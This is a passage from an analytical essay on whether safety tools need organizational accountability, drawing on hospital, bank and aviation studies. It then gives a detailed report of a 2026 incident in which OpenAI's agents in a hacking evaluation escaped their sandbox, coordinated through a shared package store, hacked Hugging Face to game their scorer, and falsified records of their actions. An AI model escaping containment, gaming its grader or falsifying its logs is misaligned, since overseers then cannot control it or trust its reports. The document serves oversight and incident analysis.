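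The J-curve also affects how to read the older studies. A company with many computers and no reorganization may just not have reorganized yet. If a survey measures it during the dip, the computers will look useless, even though they may lead the company to reorganize two years later. A trial of a safety tool that lasts a few months could also miss a benefit that appears once staff have learned which alerts to take seriously.

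These surveys predate today's AI agents, and there is little newer evidence on whole companies. EIG, an American research group, compared how widely companies in each sector used AI in 2025 with changes in the sector's productivity growth, and found mixed results. Sector averages can't show which companies changed how they worked.

### Technology that paid off alone

McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play," though in some jobs it comes close. McElheran and colleagues cite studies that found gains in programming, customer support and certain kinds of drug and materials research, all narrow tasks where AI can help without redesigning the whole business. In programming and customer support, the person who gets the AI's suggestion can usually act on it at once. A safety monitor might need less organizational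 support if its alerts went to an engineer who could pause the job personally.

Bresnahan and colleagues describe a few machines that replaced people fairly directly, such as telephone switches and cash machines, but they consider such cases rare. Even these machines changed the service and the organization around it. The supermarket barcode scanner, another of their examples, is both an acting tool and an informing tool. At the till, it saves cashiers' time as soon as a shop installs it. It also gives the head office sales data, which bring a much larger benefit, but only if someone uses them to change orders, prices or promotions.

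Better technology can also take over a job that an organization would otherwise have to do. Early billing software sent customers bills for $0.00, a mistake that many clerks would have avoided without instructions. A company could stop these bills by improving the software or by giving a clerk the authority to override it, so the two are substitutes for this problem.

### Output and avoided harm

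Companies want output, so they have a reason to use their computers well even without formal accountability. A shop owner who sees from the sales data that a product isn't selling will normally stop ordering it. Even so, many companies got little from computers alone. An AI company has less reason of its own to respond to a warning, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. The firm studies therefore probably overstate what a tool that only provides information would achieve for safety without accountability. This makes it more plausible that accountability is necessary for safety than for productivity.

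Output is also easy to see, so a company whose new computers disappoint can find out from its accounts and adjust. An AI company that ignores its monitor may get no such signal, so it might never reach the upward part of a J-curve. Outside scrutiny would have to provide some of the feedback that an ordinary business gets from sales, which again makes accountability more important.

But it is harder to hold people accountable for results that are difficult to measure. The firms in the software study could measure their employees' performance well enough to base pay on it. Nobody can easily count the accidents an AI safety team prevents, so bonuses for preventing them would run into the measurement problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The 16 per cent gain from combining software, analysis and performance pay is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company would gain by combining its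 monitors with bonuses.

The reorganization in these studies also differs from accountability. Bresnahan and colleagues measured teamwork and workers' control over their own tasks, which overlap with decision rights, but they did not measure escalation or outside scrutiny. A rule that sends serious warnings to the board moves decisions up the hierarchy, the opposite of decentralization. The finding that computers are worth more in decentralized companies is therefore not evidence that such a rule would make an AI monitor more useful.

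We also can't learn much about acting tools from computers in general. A retailer may have to change the jobs of thousands of people to benefit from its sales data, whereas a filter that blocks dangerous answers needs a small team to install and maintain it. The disappointing results for computers alone therefore shouldn't count heavily against such a filter.

Finally, these studies measure averages. A retailer that responds sensibly to its sales data 95 per cent of the time gets most of the benefit, but an AI company that acts on 95 per cent of its warnings could still ignore the one that precedes a disaster. Hospital computer systems are a closer comparison, because some exist to prevent harm to patients, and researchers can test whether they work.

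## Hospitals and banks: the same safety tool with different results

Hospitals and banks allow a more direct comparison than the surveys of firms, because many have adopted much the same safety tool and researchers can count the deaths, infections or losses that followed. Most of these tools only inform people. A surgical checklist, for instance, prompts staff to notice that a patient hasn't been given an antibiotic, but the staff still have to give it.

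### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0.

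Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, the support of its administration and a full-time data collector. The researchers told the hospitals where their care was weak, then visited and helped train the staff. Surgical teams had to stop for introductions and briefings, and three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent.

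Figures for single hospitals make it harder to tell how much the checklist itself contributed. Staff at one hospital in a rich country already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients. The checklist didn't change that figure, yet complications there fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Perhaps the briefings mattered more than the steps, or perhaps something unrelated improved. The study had no comparison hospitals, and Haynes and colleagues accept that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being observed. However, the improvement was similar whether or not a data collector was in the room.

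Ontario then introduced the checklist province-wide, without a research project to support it. From July 2010, its hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

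Low compliance could explain the disappointing result. Hospitals themselves reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, but Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety expert, expressed doubts in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed only 39 per cent of checklists after the checklist became compulsory. Patients there with a complete checklist were far less likely to die, although much of that difference probably arose because staff skipped the checklist for the sickest patients. Ontario's rule held hospitals accountable for the number of checklists they completed, but held no one accountable for whether the team had listened. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same weakness in paying teachers by test scores.

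The gap between the two studies is also smaller than it looks. If the fall in Ontario was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, deaths in the four richer hospitals fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could also have been chance. Deaths fell clearly only in the poorer hospitals, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. Ontario's hospitals probably had less to gain, though their results still rule out anything close to a halving of deaths.

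Some of the people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the Ontario study's method in a commentary published by Longwoods. The study's data on complications came from administrative records, which can miss changes that a trained observer would catch, though deaths are much harder to miss. A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results.

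*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) studied a more demanding programme at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold briefings guided by a checklist, and coaches followed up by telephone for a year. Deaths fell by 18 per cent at 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet been trained.

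| Hospitals | What came with the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities (Haynes and colleagues) | Local leader, feedback on weaknesses, team briefings | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | Public reporting of use; some kind of education at 97 of 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| US veterans, trained (Neily and colleagues) | A day of team training and a year of coaching | 1.7% | 1.4% |
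| US veterans, not yet trained | No programme yet | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The last two rows end at the same number, but the trained hospitals started out worse, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. Neily and colleagues matched hospitals with similar starting points and still found a decline about 50 per cent larger in the trained group. Each extra quarter of the programme was also associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. But regional directors had ranked their preferred training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals trained early may have been the ones most likely to improve anyway. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications improved too.

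Weak design and low compliance probably both help explain why the checklist studies found different results. That leaves moderate evidence that a checklist helps when a hospital trains its teams to use it, and little evidence that requiring staff to complete one has much effect. None of the studies tested training without a checklist, so the training may account for most of the benefit.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

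A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors put into a large vein, often in intensive care, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five precautions, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

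The programme included several forms of accountability besides the checklist of precautions, which people often credit. Each unit named a doctor and a nurse to lead the programme. Staff stopped a colleague who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency. Infection-control specialists from outside the unit counted the infections, and the teams saw the results every month. The researchers also wrote to chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, which only 13 of the 67 hospitals had been putting in their catheter kits. Six weeks later, 56 of the 67 stocked it.

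Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison units and didn't measure how often staff took the precautions. Nearly half the units supplied no figures from before the programme, although those with complete records improved at least as much. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reviews later research, which suggests that the effect was probably real. In a randomized trial in other hospitals, those using the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

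Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to copy the programme in more than 200 units, under the name Matching Michigan. By the end, adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's final rate. But the units joined in four groups, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell just as quickly. Bion, Richardson and colleagues concluded in *‘Matching Michigan’* that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service.

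This counts against the idea that the programme caused the whole fall in England, and perhaps to some extent in Michigan. But the waiting units were already under a lot of pressure, so it doesn't show that accountability makes no difference. English hospitals had been required to report some bloodstream infections since 2001, and the health department had promoted the same catheter precautions since 2007. From 2009, some hospitals stood to lose income if they couldn't show that they complied. Both groups of units therefore had the precautions and outside pressure, and the comparison tested only what the programme added.

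Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. Staff in one unit credited the programme with transforming their work. It reinforced earlier efforts in five units and changed little in 11. Only two of the 17 consistently used the checklist while inserting a catheter, as intended.

The most revealing difference between the units was how they responded to bad results. In the transformed unit, the new data showed a high infection rate that nobody had suspected. A determined senior doctor had nurses watch each catheter insertion and interrupt anyone who broke the rules, including senior doctors, and the rate fell to zero. Some other units also found high rates but dismissed them as poor data. One junior doctor elsewhere described inserting catheters with gloves as the only protective equipment, because the consultant did it that way and didn't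 allow any other way.

Few studies come as close as *Matching Michigan* to showing the same informing tool succeed or fail depending on who responds to it, but it relies on interviews and short visits. The researchers sorted units by how much staff credited the programme, not by how much infections fell, and they couldn't check the infection rates that units gave them. Units that the programme barely affected had often already established good practice by other means. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that one particular accountability arrangement is necessary. It fits better with the view that somebody senior has to take the numbers seriously, whatever the scheme.

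### Computerized drug ordering

Drug-ordering software replaces handwritten prescriptions and can warn a doctor about a wrong dose or an allergy. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to it over six days in 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred there from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8 per cent), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6 per cent) in the five months after it. Allowing for differences between the patients, the odds of death were about three times as high after the switch.

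The likely cause was delay. Staff used to order drugs while a child was still on the way, but the new system accepted no orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds. The hospital had moved its drugs to a central pharmacy at the same time, so nurses could no longer take urgent ones from a nearby cupboard.

Stanford's children's hospital introduced software from the same company in 2007. *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Longhurst and colleagues, 2010) found that the adjusted death rate fell by 20 per cent, equivalent to about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The plausible range is wide, from almost no reduction to 40 per cent.

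The two studies are hard to compare because Han and colleagues followed only transferred children, who tend to be very ill, while Longhurst and colleagues counted every patient. Each study compared a single hospital with its own past. Stanford had set up an emergency team for deteriorating patients in 2005, which may account for some of its improvement, and it had five years to learn from Pittsburgh. Del Beccaro and colleagues reported in 2006 that a third children's hospital, in Seattle, used the same company's software and saw no rise in intensive care deaths. That makes it more likely that the trouble in Pittsburgh came from how the hospital introduced the system than from the software itself.

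Neither study reports who was accountable for acting on the software's warnings, so the contrast is evidence about preparation and workflow and only indirectly about accountability. It does show that a safety tool can plausibly do serious harm without giving anyone false assurance. The Pittsburgh system also acted partly on its own, by refusing orders that came too early. An AI developer that makes every experiment wait for an automated safety check could have a milder version of this problem, and staff would then look for ways around the check.

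### Risk officers at banks

Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, large banks used broadly similar statistical models to estimate how much they could lose. The banks differed in how much power they gave the people who read the results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured that power at more than 70 of the largest listed American banking groups.

Their index draws on public filings. It records whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the board's risk committee: whether its independent members had banking experience and how often it met. The index is a weighted sum,

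index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

where each z is one of these features on a common scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis picks the weights (w) that capture as much as possible of what the features have in common. A high score means a bank whose risk officer had standing, and pay is in the index mainly as a sign of that standing.

Banks with a higher score on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Higher scores were also linked to lower tail risk across 1995 to 2010.

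A bank's approach to risk could also determine how much power it gives its risk officer, rather than the reverse. A bank that plans to take large risks might hire a powerful risk officer to manage them, which would hide any real benefit of having one. A bank that is already cautious might promote its risk officer, which would make the promotion appear to reduce risk even if it had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli related each year's risk to the previous year's index, so that the risk could not have directly caused the index. They also compared each bank with itself over time and used a method that predicts a bank's current index from its earlier history. These steps account for a bank that was always careful, but they work less well for one that became careful, for instance under a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the risky loans in the same year.

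Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the financial crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. This is consistent with the idea that whoever raises a warning should be able to report it to someone above the person whose plans it could disrupt.

The bank evidence addresses only part of the question, however. All these banks had models of some sort, and the study had no comparison group of banks with poor ones, so it can't show whether good models and strong risk officers are complements or substitutes. It also doesn't show that weak risk officers achieved nothing. Their banks lost more on average, but nobody knows what those banks would have lost without a model.

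### Brakes, alarms and pilots

Automatic emergency braking requires much less of an organization. Sensors detect that a car is about to hit the one in front, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes. Many cars have had a version that only warns the driver, which makes this an unusually good case for comparing warnings with automatic action. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, made this comparison in 2017 using police reports of crashes.

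| System | Change in crashes into the car ahead | Change in such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | −50% | −56% |

Researchers compared similar cars with and without each system, allowing for differences such as drivers' age, but people who paid extra for safety equipment may still have been more careful drivers. A later analysis, in which carmakers pooled their data with police reports, put the reduction from warning and braking together at 49 per cent. An update put it at 52 per cent in the newest cars, so about half is a fairly solid estimate.

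The brake works for a driver whom nobody supervises, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that accountability is necessary. Even the warning alone seems to prevent a quarter of these crashes. Carmakers did have to decide to install the system. Twenty of them promised in 2016 to make it standard on nearly all new cars in the United States, and they largely did so without a law requiring it. What little accountability there was applied once, when carmakers installed the system, rather than each time a car got too close to another.

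Ground-proximity warnings in aircraft fit less neatly into the division between informing and acting, because they only inform and still seem to reduce risk. The alarm warns pilots that they are about to fly into the ground, but it can't move the controls. Such crashes became much rarer after the United States began to require the alarm on airliners in the 1970s, and rarer again when newer versions added a map of the terrain ahead. No one has a controlled estimate of the alarm's effect, since radar, navigation and training improved over the same decades. Still, specialists generally regard it as one of the most successful safety devices in aviation.

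The cockpit alarm works because the pilot who hears it is at the controls, doesn't need permission to respond and has practised the climb many times. Pilots also have a strong incentive to act, since ignoring a true warning could kill them. An AI company's monitor usually has none of these advantages. Its alert may go to someone who has to persuade a manager, has never rehearsed stopping a training run and would suffer no more than anyone else if the model did harm.

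Even pilots sometimes disregard the alarm. In 2012 a Sukhoi passenger jet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit a mountain 38 seconds after its warning system first alerted the crew, killing all 45 people on board. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain assumed that the system's map was faulty and switched the system off, and a simulation showed that climbing up to 24 seconds after the first warning would have saved the aircraft. More accountability would hardly have helped a pilot whose own life was at stake. He didn't believe the warning, so the remedy had to be an alarm that pilots trust or a rule that they climb before questioning it.

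The US Air Force has gone further with some of its F-16 fighters, which since 2014 have been able to take over from the pilot and fly themselves away from the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out in hard turns and could not have responded to a warning.

Taking the decision away from people has its own dangers. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in 2018 and 2019 false readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software acted without waiting for a manager to respond to a warning. The failures of accountability came earlier, when Boeing chose the design, told pilots little about it and persuaded the regulator that it was safe. An AI developer that lets software shut down models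 or block users would similarly need to make someone accountable for the software's mistakes before it goes into use, because there may be no time to overrule it afterwards.

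## Incident report: warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

AI companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to establish when staff received a warning and what they did next, as air-accident investigators often can for a flight crew. One exception is the technical report OpenAI released on August 26, 2026, about how its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives the dates of its alerts and some of what staff did about them.

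In July, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools and can work for days without a person directing each step. It put them in sandboxes and left out many of the safeguards that customers' models have, to see their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they used a shared store of software packages as a message board, and some got onto the internet.

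*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks with no valid solution. They had already worked out how to cheat to get the right answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the cheating past the automated scorer. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

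### Signals and decisions from May to July

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and unauthorized internet access | None that OpenAI reports | Escalation |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders found the source; on-call staff advised against stopping it | Decision |
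| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of the software store | Staff repaired the store; evaluations resumed on July 7 | Escalation of what colleagues already knew |
| July 8 to 13 | No alert in OpenAI's list of key events | Evaluations continued during the breach | Tools, or the choice of where to use them |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face | Nothing obvious, but the breach was over |

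The internal team first noticed the agents more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI doesn't say how, or whether the team told anyone. But in July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board, so what the team saw must not have reached them.

The delay probably did more damage than it would have with an ordinary security fault, because OpenAI was training models at the time. It later found that, in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission. Some of the probing earned rewards, which made it more likely to happen again. Stopping the run in May might have produced a model less inclined to do the same things in July. A company that ignores an early warning can therefore end up with models that are harder for its later safety tools to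 control.

On June 27 a cybersecurity tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for ways into other machines on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the software store to leave each other messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. This is the clearest failure of decision-making in the record, since the tool had worked and the responders had understood much of what it showed.

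Agents had created two administrator accounts in the software store the evening before, but OpenAI describes its staff finding evidence of that takeover only on July 5. A more thorough investigation on June 27 might have led to different advice.

OpenAI hasn't explained why the staff gave this advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so they may have thought the alert showed only that the test was working. They may also have lacked the authority to stop the test, or been reluctant to delay their colleagues. Better training or a more specific alert would help staff who misread the alert, but would do little for those who understood it and felt unable to interfere.

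OpenAI responded much more strongly in July. The agents' heavy activity crashed the software store late on July 4, and an alert the next day led responders to discover the takeover. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials that day. By the end of the following day, staff had also blocked the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the store and informed the software's maker. The company clearly had people who could act quickly, but they lacked the information that colleagues had gathered in May and June, so they treated the problem as a software fault and didn't realize that agents were cooperating. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had got back onto the internet and built a new message board.

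OpenAI's list of key events contains no other alert until July 19. On July 9, network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another route. The controls were an acting tool and worked as intended. The block could also have served as a warning, but OpenAI doesn't record that anyone received one. The agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and copied its source code on July 13.

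Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts on the software store. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so discovered that its own models had carried out the attack.

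### Ignored warnings or inadequate tools?

The public explanation of the incident changed within 16 days. On August 10, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the agents' collusion for weeks, which suggested a failure of detection. OpenAI's technical report then revealed the sightings in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

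OpenAI partly accepts that it failed to act. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published with the technical report, acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. The summary also says that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. The technical report says only that they "could" have, which concedes that a better response was possible but not that OpenAI's response fell below a standard.

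The other explanation is that the tools were not good enough. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI has published two findings that support this view.

Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors to read models' chains of thought during many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

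That is plausible, because the agents were open in their reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents put a lot of work into falsifying records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their thoughts. OpenAI also could not count on the agents to report one another. Platformer notes that a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases of agents even briefly considering alerting a human.

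But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, when it knew what had happened. For its retrospective review, it improved the monitor to better catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It doesn't say whether the "more than a day" estimate comes from the improved monitor. If it does, the estimate is based partly on testing the monitor on behaviour it had already been adjusted to catch. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have caught this one too.

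Even if the estimate is right, a day is less notice than OpenAI already had from the June alert, which came two weeks before the breach.

The other finding comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. This propensity can fall more than 100-fold in the production setup, which includes the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers use. The setup is an acting tool, and a reduction that large could have prevented much of the harm regardless of who was on call.

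OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, however, and the evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. Even at a hundredth of the rate, some might still have tried to break out, and one success could have helped all the others through the message board. OpenAI had also deliberately left out safeguards. Its filters for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so this doesn't show that the filters could distinguish the break-in from the test.

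The evidence fits a failure to act in May and June, then a lack of tools between July 7 and July 19. The lack of tools was also partly organizational, because OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but had concentrated them on other work, either because somebody had decided where they should run or because nobody had considered these evaluations.

If the newer monitor had been running in July but staff had responded to its alert as they did to the one in June, the evaluation would have continued. If OpenAI had kept its old tools but required staff to stop after a serious alert, they would have stopped the evaluation on June 27. That might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI did halt its cybersecurity evaluations in early July and then restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing. With no monitor on the new runs, staff would have had little reason to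 stop again on July 8. Having both the newer monitor and a requirement to stop would have been the most reliable way to prevent the breach, as the complementarity claim predicts.

The incident gives less support to the claim that accountability is necessary. The July 5 alert led to real repairs, and the July 19 alert led staff to shut the evaluation down, under much the same arrangements that had failed in June. A tool that informs people can evidently do some good even in a company with poor escalation. But OpenAI had on-call staff and leaders responsible for incidents, so some accountability was in place.

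### A duty to pause

OpenAI first responded with stronger barriers, including tighter sandboxes and further limits on internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also paused some training and later rewrote its safety framework. Its changes to how it handles alerts bear most directly on accountability.

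OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations for any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people who can end the experiment, at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

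In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the work unless someone can show that the alert is wrong, so the work stops even when staff are unsure. The rule would have required a pause in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because the alert was correct and the responders knew where it came from.

OpenAI is therefore writing a list of triggers, with a set response for each level of severity. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which would have covered what staff saw in May and June. The company also says it will specify which teams must respond and who can make the main decisions, such as pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. The rule on restarts may be as important as the rule on pauses, given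 what followed the restart on July 7.

The new timetable would also have helped on July 19. Under it, staff should have paused the evaluation by about 13:03, an hour after that day's alert. The agents did not read the 956 secrets until 14:43.

A decision to stop is only useful if staff can carry it out. OpenAI thought it had shut down all work involving this family of research models by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. It is now developing software that can find and halt evaluations across the company. It is also working on a way for its alert tool, which now only informs people, to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

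Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI described the 30-minute notification as a goal and the pause as an expectation, and was still developing the triggers. It did not publish the names or positions of the people who would have the authority to make each decision. The plan also doesn't cover incentives. An engineer who pauses an expensive training run over an alert that proves harmless needs to know that it won't count against them, especially if such alerts are common. Without that assurance, declaring the alert false may be the easiest way to meet the 30-minute deadline.

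It is also unclear how far up the company the warnings went. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board independently oversees safety. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when that committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

### What the outside investigators could examine

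OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had found in the data. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

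OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. Wijk and colleagues could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. Although the June 27 alert fell within the agreed dates, none of the questions covered it. No outsider in this investigation could ask why staff had let the evaluation continue, so the public has only OpenAI's account on that point.

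OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which they needed to read so much text. Relying on these models was another weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had taken part in the attack and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They couldn't run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers.

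Blumenthal's letter, citing The New York Times, accuses OpenAI of dictating the terms and providing data on only one week. That is slightly unfair, because the formal scope covered 18 days, but it is close to what the investigators received. The senator also points to other researchers' later discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June and cut off access to it. If they are right, the company had another early warning, though its August report doesn't describe it as one.

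Common Dreams quotes two other critics, the experts Arnold and Llerena, who say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. They stress that OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still going on and kept supplying data they asked for. Their work also added facts missing from OpenAI's report, such as the agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face and evidence that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. This falsification matters for any monitor that relies on such records.

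The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare the investigation with. It was a clear improvement on a company investigating itself in private, but it falls far short of an air-accident inquiry, where investigators choose their own questions. In July, according to The Decoder, METR itself urged AI companies to let independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, including how the motives behind them arose in training. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how such motives arose.

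The investigators also write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this pressure affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced a cruder version of the same conflict, and it greatly distorted their reports. Nobody has an independent set of findings to compare with the investigators' report, so the extent of any distortion is unknown.

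Some officials may be able to get answers without being invited. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack and its response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### What one incident can prove

One case is enough to show that a monitor can detect danger without preventing harm. Here, a capable company received a correct warning about its own models, traced it to the source and still let the activity continue.

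This incident can't show how often companies ignore such warnings, since these became public only because a breach followed and the victim went public. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Those disclosures suggest that poor containment was not unique to OpenAI, but they don't show whether staff at Anthropic or Meta ignored warnings.

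One case also cannot show that the decision on June 27 was unreasonable given what the staff knew. That depends on how many similar alerts they had seen and how many were harmless. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, the on-call staff may have learned that such alerts could wait, but the company would also have had many earlier chances to notice a pattern.

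OpenAI could settle part of this question by publishing how many severe alerts its monitors raise, how many lead to a pause, and how many that staff dismiss as false turn out to be real.

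## Two warnings that were reviewed and set aside

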